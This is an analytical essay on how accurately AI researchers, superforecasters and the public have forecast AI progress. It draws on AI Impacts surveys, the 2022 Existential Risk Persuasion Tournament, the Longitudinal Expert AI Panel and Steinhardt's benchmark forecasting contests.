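AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in almost the same words in every survey. The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Grace and colleagues put the 2022 figure at 2060. The latest results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but respondents answered in December 2024.

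To produce these dates, analysts fit a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gives, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A difference of a year or two between survey rounds therefore means little.

The overall change is too large to explain that way. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to changed forecasts. All three revisions moved the expected date earlier. Unbiased forecasters should revise in both directions, so the pattern suggests that earlier respondents underestimated the pace of progress, at least if later ones are closer to the truth. However, there have been only three revisions, and no one can score an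 HLMI forecast yet.

Some of the change may reflect who answered. The largest revision came in 2023, when AI Impacts began inviting authors from six venues instead of two. ChatGPT had also come out since the previous round. Portfolio reports that about 10% of invitees responded in the latest round, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner.

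The medians pool every subfield, so we can't tell from them which researchers revised their forecasts. A language researcher who moved the HLMI date earlier after 2022 was responding to events in their own subfield, but a roboticist who did the same was probably relying on news from another subfield, since nothing as dramatic had happened in robotics. If most of the revision came from researchers like the roboticist, the HLMI medians reflect how news spreads through the field more than they reflect combined specialist knowledge.

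### When AI research itself will be automated

AI researchers have firsthand knowledge of one occupation, their own. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI research to be automated later than truck driving, shop work or surgery. In 2023, the question about automating AI research was the one respondents skipped most often, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

Researchers also gave late dates for the automation of work in general. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2016 gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance within 100 years. In the latest round, the combined forecast was 2098, still 56 years after the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

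Automating AI research could speed up the rest of AI, so a late date for it makes acceleration less likely. Most respondents in 2016 were not convinced by the argument that such automation would set off a rapid feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion. Half gave the argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI.

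The late date now looks doubtful, at least for large parts of the job. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The claim that most of the work will be automated within a few years is also itself a forecast by people close to the subject.

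There is some evidence that AI help is speeding up research. In November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce the estimate. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may overstate gains on messier work, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In Hanson's arithmetic, a single doubling would cut a wait of 180 years to 90. The pace would have to keep doubling to cut the wait to a few decades.

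Anthropic's staff no longer treat their own work as especially safe from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of them thought AI could handle 80% or more of their present work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. The staff include many people who aren't researchers, and they work for a company that sells AI, so they don't represent the published researchers AI Impacts surveys well. But they use the most capable models every day.

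Even so, both groups were more willing to predict that AI would make a major discovery than that it would take over most of their own tasks. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of American adults. The difference is partly due to the questions, since a system needs to succeed only once to make a discovery but has to be reliable across a wide range of tasks to do 80% of a job.

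### The estimates that have aged worst

Hanson's extrapolations also imply how far each subfield should have come by now. At Cardie's pace of 1% a year, language processing would reach human level in 2093 and be 33% of the way there in 2026. At Kautz's pace, it would reach human level in 2196 and be 15% of the way there in 2026. The surveys' dated milestones for particular language tasks allow a more exact test, but both percentages already look much too low. Models now write working software from instructions in ordinary language and can handle difficult specialist questions, as o3's virology result showed. Answering deeper questions was the part of language that Norvig still considered far off in 2014. No agreed scale converts such achievements into a percentage, and models may lack abilities that a language researcher would count as essential, but it would be hard to argue that 85% of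 the distance remains.

Dollar's estimate of under 1% in 20 years for robotic grasping has not failed in the same way. It implies almost no visible progress by 2026, and success at writing code is not evidence of how well a robot picks up an unfamiliar object. Husfeldt's figure of under 0.5%, for explanations that people can understand, is harder to judge. Language models produce readable explanations on request, but these may be wrong about how the system reached its answer.

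Kautz had told Hanson that progress in language was accelerating. If the pace had doubled in the second decade and kept doubling every decade, Kautz's 10% would imply human-level language ability around 2045, about 150 years earlier than Hanson's method gives.

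## Subject experts, generalist forecasters and simple extrapolation compared

Nobody can score the estimates on Hanson's list exactly, because his respondents never said what 15% of the way to human-level language ability would look like. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It asked experts and superforecasters about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, using questions with dates and checkable answers. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

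*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review from a few months before the tournament, found too little data to say whether good generalists outperform experts. The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts when it announced the first scores. An older series of posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers, but this hardly matters because the groups are so close in size.

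### Four AI results that both groups thought unlikely

Four of the resolved questions were about AI capabilities. Three of them covered performance on benchmarks, namely MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group gave to the actual outcomes.

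| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' 8.6% gives a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

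The Brier score understates the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts implied odds of about 11 to 1 against a gold medal, while the superforecasters' implied 42 to 1. Across the four results, experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did.

The forecasts for the three test scores should be judged more leniently than those for the olympiad. The 21.4% for MATH is presumably the chance that experts gave to a score at least as high as the one models reached. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will give such a result less than 50% about half of the time, so 21.4% on its own is not a sign of poor forecasting. However, all eight figures are below 50%, and three of the superforecasters' four are below 10%, which suggests a bias. But much the same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so a group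 that failed to foresee it was likely to be wrong on all of them.

The experts were forecasting broadly within their own field, while most superforecasters were outside theirs, so this result favours the view that subject knowledge matters. The superforecasters also expected progress to come too slowly, as we would expect under that view from people who hear about advances late. However, these results don't separate the AI experts by subfield, so we can't tell whether language researchers did better than, say, roboticists.

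### Experts also expected more from climate technology

The AI experts may have done better because they knew more, or because specialists tend to have high expectations of the technology they study, which happened to be accurate for AI after 2022. The climate questions help somewhat to separate these explanations.

In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, which was 40% too low, and the experts' had been $3.50, which was 53% too low. Both groups were much further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air. The machines captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes, or 32 times the true figure, and experts had predicted 600,000 tonnes, or 60 times.

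Experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. This pattern is consistent with experts simply being more optimistic about technology, with no special insight into it. It also fits Tetlock's older finding that experts overestimate change.

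But two climate results can't establish this. The climate specialists and the AI specialists were different people, and the AI specialists may have had better reasons for their optimism. A better test would use AI questions on which progress was disappointing. If specialists still beat generalists on those, their knowledge would be a more likely explanation than their optimism.

### Near parity over all 38 questions

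Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, a gap of that size separates the 50th percentile from the 57th.

The groups scored nearly the same partly because many questions left little room for one forecaster to outscore another. If one forecaster gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and no attack occurs, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The difference is tiny even if the first forecaster understands nuclear politics much better than the second. In the average, the many questions on which everyone did well then dilute the few on which the groups differed sharply, like those about AI.

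Still, informed people did do better on the questions than uninformed ones. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This resembles Tetlock's earlier results, in which undergraduates did far worse than experts but extra expertise added little. But superforecasters also have proven forecasting skill that the public lacks, so their lead over the public doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from knowledge.

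### "No change" and trend lines

Individual participants failed to beat "no change" and trend extrapolation in large part because of the choice of questions. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

A forecast of "no change" would have done very badly on the AI questions. No AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2022, so this rule would have put the chance of one doing so at zero and received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Both groups of people scored only slightly better.

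In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, checked forecasts from a separate survey in which participants predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. These results allow a comparison between people's forecasts and a forecast of "no change" on AI questions alone. Some starting scores rose when OpenAI's o3 appeared, and for these the table gives the scores before and after.

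| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

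The median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, even if the no-change forecast starts from the scores with o3. The median was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so people do not always underestimate AI progress. These participants forecast only about a year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament forecast two or three years ahead, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT and its successors. The median forecast also had the usual advantage of an aggregate over an individual forecast.

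Extending a trend would have been hard because FrontierMath was so new that it had almost no past scores. A forecaster would have predicted very high scores by the end of the year if they took the jump from 2% to 24% as the normal effect of a new model, but a score not far above 24% if they took it as a one-off. The actual result, 40.7%, was between the two. To choose well between these readings, a forecaster had to judge how unusual o3 was, which is partly a question about AI research.

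On benchmarks, choosing which trend to extrapolate can involve as much judgement, often unstated, as forecasting without a trend. A fair comparison between experts and extrapolation therefore requires the organisers to set the extrapolation rule before they know the results. Choosing a trend is less difficult for quantities with a long history, such as the share of taxi trips in driverless cars.

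Combined forecasts do better against simple rules than individual forecasts do. The tournament's median forecast showed weak signs of beating the "no change" rule, but not the trend rule. Metaculus reports that its combined forecasts on AI questions clearly outperform naive forecasts. Neither result measures how well any one specialist would have done alone.

### Experts answering outside their domain

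The tournament also comes closer than any other scored study to testing forecasts outside people's own fields. Its experts came from several domains and also answered questions about the others. A specialist in nuclear weapons might forecast a benchmark score, while an AI specialist might forecast the price of hydrogen. If the institute compared each person's accuracy inside and outside their own field, it could directly measure how much accuracy they lose outside it.

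The institute's summary of the results gives neither a separate score for experts outside their domain nor the size of that group. The 0.18 figure is only indirect evidence. It is the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants, so if experts outside their domain formed one of those groups, they were at most 0.18 standard deviations behind the best, and possibly not behind at all. Any loss of accuracy from forecasting outside one's domain would then have been too small for the tournament to detect.

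Such a result would suggest that vision researchers lose little accuracy when they forecast progress in language, because nuclear policy is much further from AI than one subfield of AI is from another. But an average over all 38 questions could hide a large loss of accuracy on AI. Nuclear and climate specialists might have done badly on the four AI results and made up for it on events that were obviously unlikely. To rule this out, the institute would have to compare AI experts with other experts on the AI questions alone.

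The scores don't show whose long-range views to trust either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially those from AI, and that four months of discussion did not bring the two groups much closer. To test whether short-range accuracy could settle the disagreement, the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. It found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on any of the risks.

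This finding means only that accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to be on a particular side. It doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless for predicting long-range accuracy, since nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

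### Four professions with similar forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey run by Murphy and colleagues, extends the comparison to computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, whose forecasts were similar. The panel also includes around 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public.

The organisers compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 20. That would be surprisingly many if the comparisons were independent, but the same people appear in many of them. The organisers conclude that the number is similar to what chance would give. The result is compatible with small differences between professions, but not with the popular view that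 economists are pessimistic about AI progress and engineers are optimistic.

Real differences between groups of this size can also go undetected. The second survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. Asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. With opinions this scattered, the computer scientists' average would have to differ from the economists' by roughly 13 percentage points before a standard statistical test could be expected to detect the difference.

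The professional groups also have more similar information than their names suggest. The policy specialists work on AI policy, so they read much the same benchmark results and company announcements as the computer scientists. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the industry group lacks early access to the leading companies' results, which people who trust specialists consider the most important advantage.

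### Why agreement does not show accuracy

Even if the professions agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong because of a shared bias. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about how much AI would advance, but both underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. If the experts had adopted the superforecasters' numbers, the two groups would have agreed, but the experts' forecasts would have been less accurate.

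The panel's question about work hours shows one way groups can share an error. Before they forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, panellists saw an estimate of the current share, 2%, from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. An economist and a computer scientist who both started from 2% and multiplied it by some growth rate would have reached similar answers. If the true starting value was about twice as high, both answers would probably have been too low.

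Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it from separate information. An economist might forecast the spread of AI from the history of electricity, while an engineer forecasts it from sales to companies. If both arrive at the same number, each method gives some support to the other. Comparing medians alone can't show whether forecasters who agree used separate information. The panel's organisers could check this in the written reasons it collects along with the forecasts, which ran to 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

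### The disputed scenario question

One of the panel's most quoted results caused confusion about what the experts had forecast. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

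Readers raised two objections. The first was that some accounts of the result left out the words "most closely". The rapid scenario can be the closest of the three descriptions even if many of its details never come true, so a 23% chance that it is the best match is not a 23% chance that it will happen.

The second, more serious objection was that the question asked for vote shares rather than probabilities. Panellists had to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist might be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

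The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The numbers are the same, but they no longer measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

To score well on this form of question, a panellist must predict both what AI will be able to do and how several hundred colleagues will describe it. An economist who knows the panel well could therefore outscore a language researcher who understands the technology better.

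### Panel forecasts that events have already tested

Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but AI benchmark scores have risen quickly enough that some of its forecasts can be checked early. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%. Under the question's rules, later, harder problems can't lower the result, so the 2026 outcome will be at least 33%.

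The five-year miss makes the experts' forecast look worse than it was. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the organisers asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so in one sense GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question asked about the best single model.

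The median expert probably hadn't ruled out a score of 33% in 2026, but the published median doesn't show how likely that expert thought it was. Some generalists expected much faster progress than the typical expert did. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The panel also seems to have expected too little progress on FrontierMath. In mid-2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. About 23% of the experts expected at least 90%, which the organisers count as exhausting the benchmark. The best single-run score was 29% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), and 40.7% at the end of that year. If scores kept rising at the pace of 2025, they would pass 75% between late 2026 and the end of 2027, depending on whether one counts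 the jump that came with o3. Scores often rise more slowly when only the hardest problems remain, but they would have to slow a great deal for the experts' 2030 figure to be right.

The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts for an 80% success rate, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

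The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and covered most of the increase the experts expected for the whole year. The final figure can't be lower, but the experts' forecast could still be close if no later model does much better.

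Specialists might expect to do well on all three forecasts, because they concern software and mathematics, the dates are near, and the benchmarks are familiar to people in the field. But the institute gives a single median of all its experts' forecasts for each, so a language researcher's forecast counts the same as an economist's. The panel already records everyone's profession, so its organisers could publish accuracy scores by profession once enough questions have resolved. Those scores would be more informative than further comparisons of what each profession expects.

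### How superforecasters changed their minds

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts. The panel's first surveys showed the same tendency, but weaker. By spring 2026, it had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median date for AGI, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Both dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

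The institute observed part of this change in the same people. It asked panellists in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 stands for the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which shrank the gap between the two groups by about half. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

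Superforecasters may have caught up because, like Tetlock's foxes, they are good at revising their beliefs when new evidence arrives. In that case, their disadvantage in 2022 was mostly out-of-date information, which a diligent outsider can correct. They may also have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them, which would require much less understanding of AI. It will be hard to tell these explanations apart from the panel's next results, because the two groups now make nearly the same forecasts. Their medians for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 differ by only six minutes.

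## Forecasts of progress in language and mathematics

Many forecasts about language and mathematics gave dates that have now passed, so they are useful for checking whether people outside language research misjudged its pace more than people inside it. The oldest come from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when 32 milestones would become feasible. Between 24 and 52 randomly assigned people judged each milestone, so most answers probably came from researchers outside the relevant subfield.

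### The milestones of 2016

The table gives the year by which respondents thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. Nobody has run an official test of most of these tasks, so the dates in the last column are approximate.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | When a system could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2022–2023 |
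| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021, on a loose reading |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | No agreed date |

Some of these dates depend on how one reads the question. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 such software looked for copied passages, which ChatGPT rarely produces, but many newer detectors also look for signs of AI writing. For the Python task, the system was supposed to be given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. OpenAI's Codex could write quicksort in 2021, but its training data contained many copies of that program, so a strict reader could say that it reproduced a memorized answer.

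The research mathematics milestone is the most disputed. Its full description requires a system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems it proves. Models have since produced proofs of new results, but mathematicians have often chosen the problem or repaired the argument, so people who agree about what a model did can still disagree about whether it reached the milestone.

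The errors were much larger in mathematics than in language. Respondents expected to wait 9.6 years for the school essay, roughly 50% longer than the actual wait of about six and a half years. They expected to wait 33.8 years for the Putnam, more than three times the actual wait of about nine and a half years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

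A likely reason is that respondents saw contest mathematics as related to research mathematics, which they expected to take a decade longer, and not as something a language model might learn. In 2016, automated proof was a small subfield with its own methods and slow progress, but the systems that eventually did well on contest problems were developed from language models. A forecaster who knew only automated proof or only language could have missed this, because predicting it required judging how far success in one subfield would carry over to the other.

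Alexander takes a kinder view of the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, which opens with the claim that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom Grace asked to predict it. This is fair for the language forecasts but not for the mathematics forecasts. In 2016, three years before GPT-2, it was bold to forecast that machines would write good school essays within ten years, and that forecast was off by only about three years.

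### How later surveys changed the dates

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) repeated many of the 2016 survey's questions in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They surveyed 296 conference authors, most of whom replied in late 2019. The respondents expected 13 of 18 repeated milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. Their forecasts were 29.3 years earlier for the Putnam competition and 11.9 years earlier for publishable theorems. They expected an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had expected one by 2059.

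The revisions are more impressive than they look because the 2019 question set a stricter standard. It required that someone had done the task and made the result public, while the 2016 question required only that the task be feasible. The team suggests that new language-processing methods may explain the change in the bestseller forecast. If so, researchers had begun to revise their views well before ChatGPT.

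The exact dates are less reliable than the direction of change. Grace and her co-authors reported 2049 for the bestseller, and Zhang and colleagues later reported 2059 from the same 2016 answers. The dates differ by ten years only because the two teams combined the individual forecasts differently.

How accurate the 2016 respondents seem also depends on when their forecasts are checked. According to Zhang and colleagues, the respondents' forecasts implied that about four milestones would have been reached by January 2022. Only two had been, both in games. The shortfall was within the range of chance, but at the time it looked like a weak sign of overoptimism. Within about a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the language forecasts look too cautious.

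Researchers could also fail to predict a result that was only months away. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the human benchmark on all Atari games by 2024. Five to six months after they answered, DeepMind announced that its system had done so.

AI had arguably reached some of the milestones by the time of the 2023 survey. The discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* includes the complaint that experts that year did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, although it could probably already do so. Part of this error may come from the method, because the curves that analysts fit to the answers put all of the probability after the survey date. The fitted curve would give a future date even for a respondent who thought that models could already write such programs.

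Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for AI as a whole changed much more than forecasts for particular tasks. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier and 11 of the tasks moved later. The 2023 forecast still put publishable theorems 22 years away and solutions to long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, 27 years away. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on the separate tasks, the two would probably have moved more closely together.

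The machine-learning researchers in these surveys, most of whom probably worked in other subfields, expected progress in language somewhat later than it came, and progress in mathematics much later. None of the surveys reports the milestone answers by subfield, so they can't show whether the few language researchers did better.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a sharper test by paying for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Some 60 to 70 people predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were tests for language models, MATH (the set of competition problems) and MMLU (the multiple-choice exam). The other two were vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what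 is happening in short videos. The other vision test uses CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, to measure how often a system still names a picture correctly after someone has altered it slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
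| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The contest is valuable because the same people forecast all four scores. They were generalists, so each benchmark lay outside their field. Their forecasts were close on video, slightly too high on altered images, and far too low on the two language-model benchmarks. If their main handicap had been learning late about AI progress in general, they should have predicted too little progress on all four. Much of the difference seems to have arisen because language models improved abruptly in those months and vision systems did not.

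Steinhardt (2022) concluded in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. Both the MATH and the MMLU results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. But the size of the MATH error was partly due to luck, because Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too optimistic.

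The errors might be due to the small prizes, about $20 per person per question, or to the website, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be. Steinhardt had a partial check on this because he paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast 2026 MATH scores on a website without such limits. Minerva's 2022 score was still at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

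Steinhardt did not claim that researchers had forecast progress more accurately. MATH was in his own field, since his group had created it, yet he found it surprisingly fast when the forecasters predicted in 2021 that models would pass 50% by 2025. He also believed that he expected faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

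This suggests that specialists would have done worse than the outsiders in 2021, but the evidence is weak. Steinhardt had not recorded his own forecast, and he based his view of his colleagues on conversation. He urged researchers to register forecasts for the following year so that somebody could check them.

### A specialist forecast that worked

He followed his own advice in July 2022, when he spent an hour with his research group listing considerations, looking up figures and revising first guesses. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives the resulting forecasts and the reasons for them, so readers can see what subject knowledge contributed.

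The record on MATH had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and extending that trend for a year from 50.3% gives 85.1%. Steinhardt saw that on other benchmarks early leaps usually give way to slower gains, so he guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of its recent pace, which gives 71%. He also added up the gains from further possible improvements to Minerva, such as training it on more data or combining its answers in a better way. His final median was about 73%. The result in June 2023 was 69.6%, more than 15 points below the extended trend.

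The MMLU forecast shows more clearly what an outsider might miss. The record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the exam's 57, Minerva scored about 75% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain (75 − 54.9) × 19/57, or about 6.7 points, and reach 74.2%. When Steinhardt wrote, the Hypermind median for the following June was 72.5%, lower than this combination of two existing models would already have scored.

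The MMLU result was GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt had leaned towards 83%, and the result was well within his range. For the second year running, the result was far outside the range predicted on Hypermind, though forecasters there had another month in which to read his post. They did better on MATH, where their July median was 64.1%.

People could also forecast well without knowing the field. Volunteers on Metaculus had a median forecast of 74% for MATH, and their forecasts were so close to Steinhardt's that he moved his own towards theirs. He later judged them slightly more accurate than himself. Some of them may have been AI researchers, since anyone can take part, but their success at least shows that a public crowd could find the relevant facts.

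In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities to the eventual MATH and MMLU scores than superforecasters did, which is consistent with the Hypermind results. Steinhardt noticed that the superforecasters' early MATH forecasts had put only a 5% chance on a score above 55%, apparently because they hadn't allowed for Minerva. The experts may just have heard about Minerva in time. One participant in both contests later said they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Such inside knowledge is an advantage, but people who have it are often not free to use it.

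In 2022 Steinhardt guessed that experts were worse than generalist forecasters, but after the second year, in 2023, he ranked them higher. He thought that better forecasters might have been more willing to put their names down, but he gave more weight to effort. His 2022 guess was about remarks experts made in hallways, whereas in 2023 they gave written numbers with some money at stake. If he is right, working in the field helps mainly when researchers sit down and calculate, and their casual impressions of its pace may be no better than an outsider's.

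Even the forecasters who did well over one year were too cautious over longer periods. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for accuracy on MATH was 83% in mid-2024 and 88% in mid-2025. A separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had expected 52% by mid-2025.

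### What language researchers believed about one another

People who want to know what language specialists expect usually ask a few of them, who may misreport their colleagues' views. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP) know opinion in their own field. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers to give their views on disputed questions and predict how others would answer.

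The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling (using larger models, more data and more computing power) could solve real-world problems. They also overestimated the community's faith in benchmarks. They underestimated how many colleagues thought that linguistic structure was important, or that designers needed to build helpful assumptions into their models.

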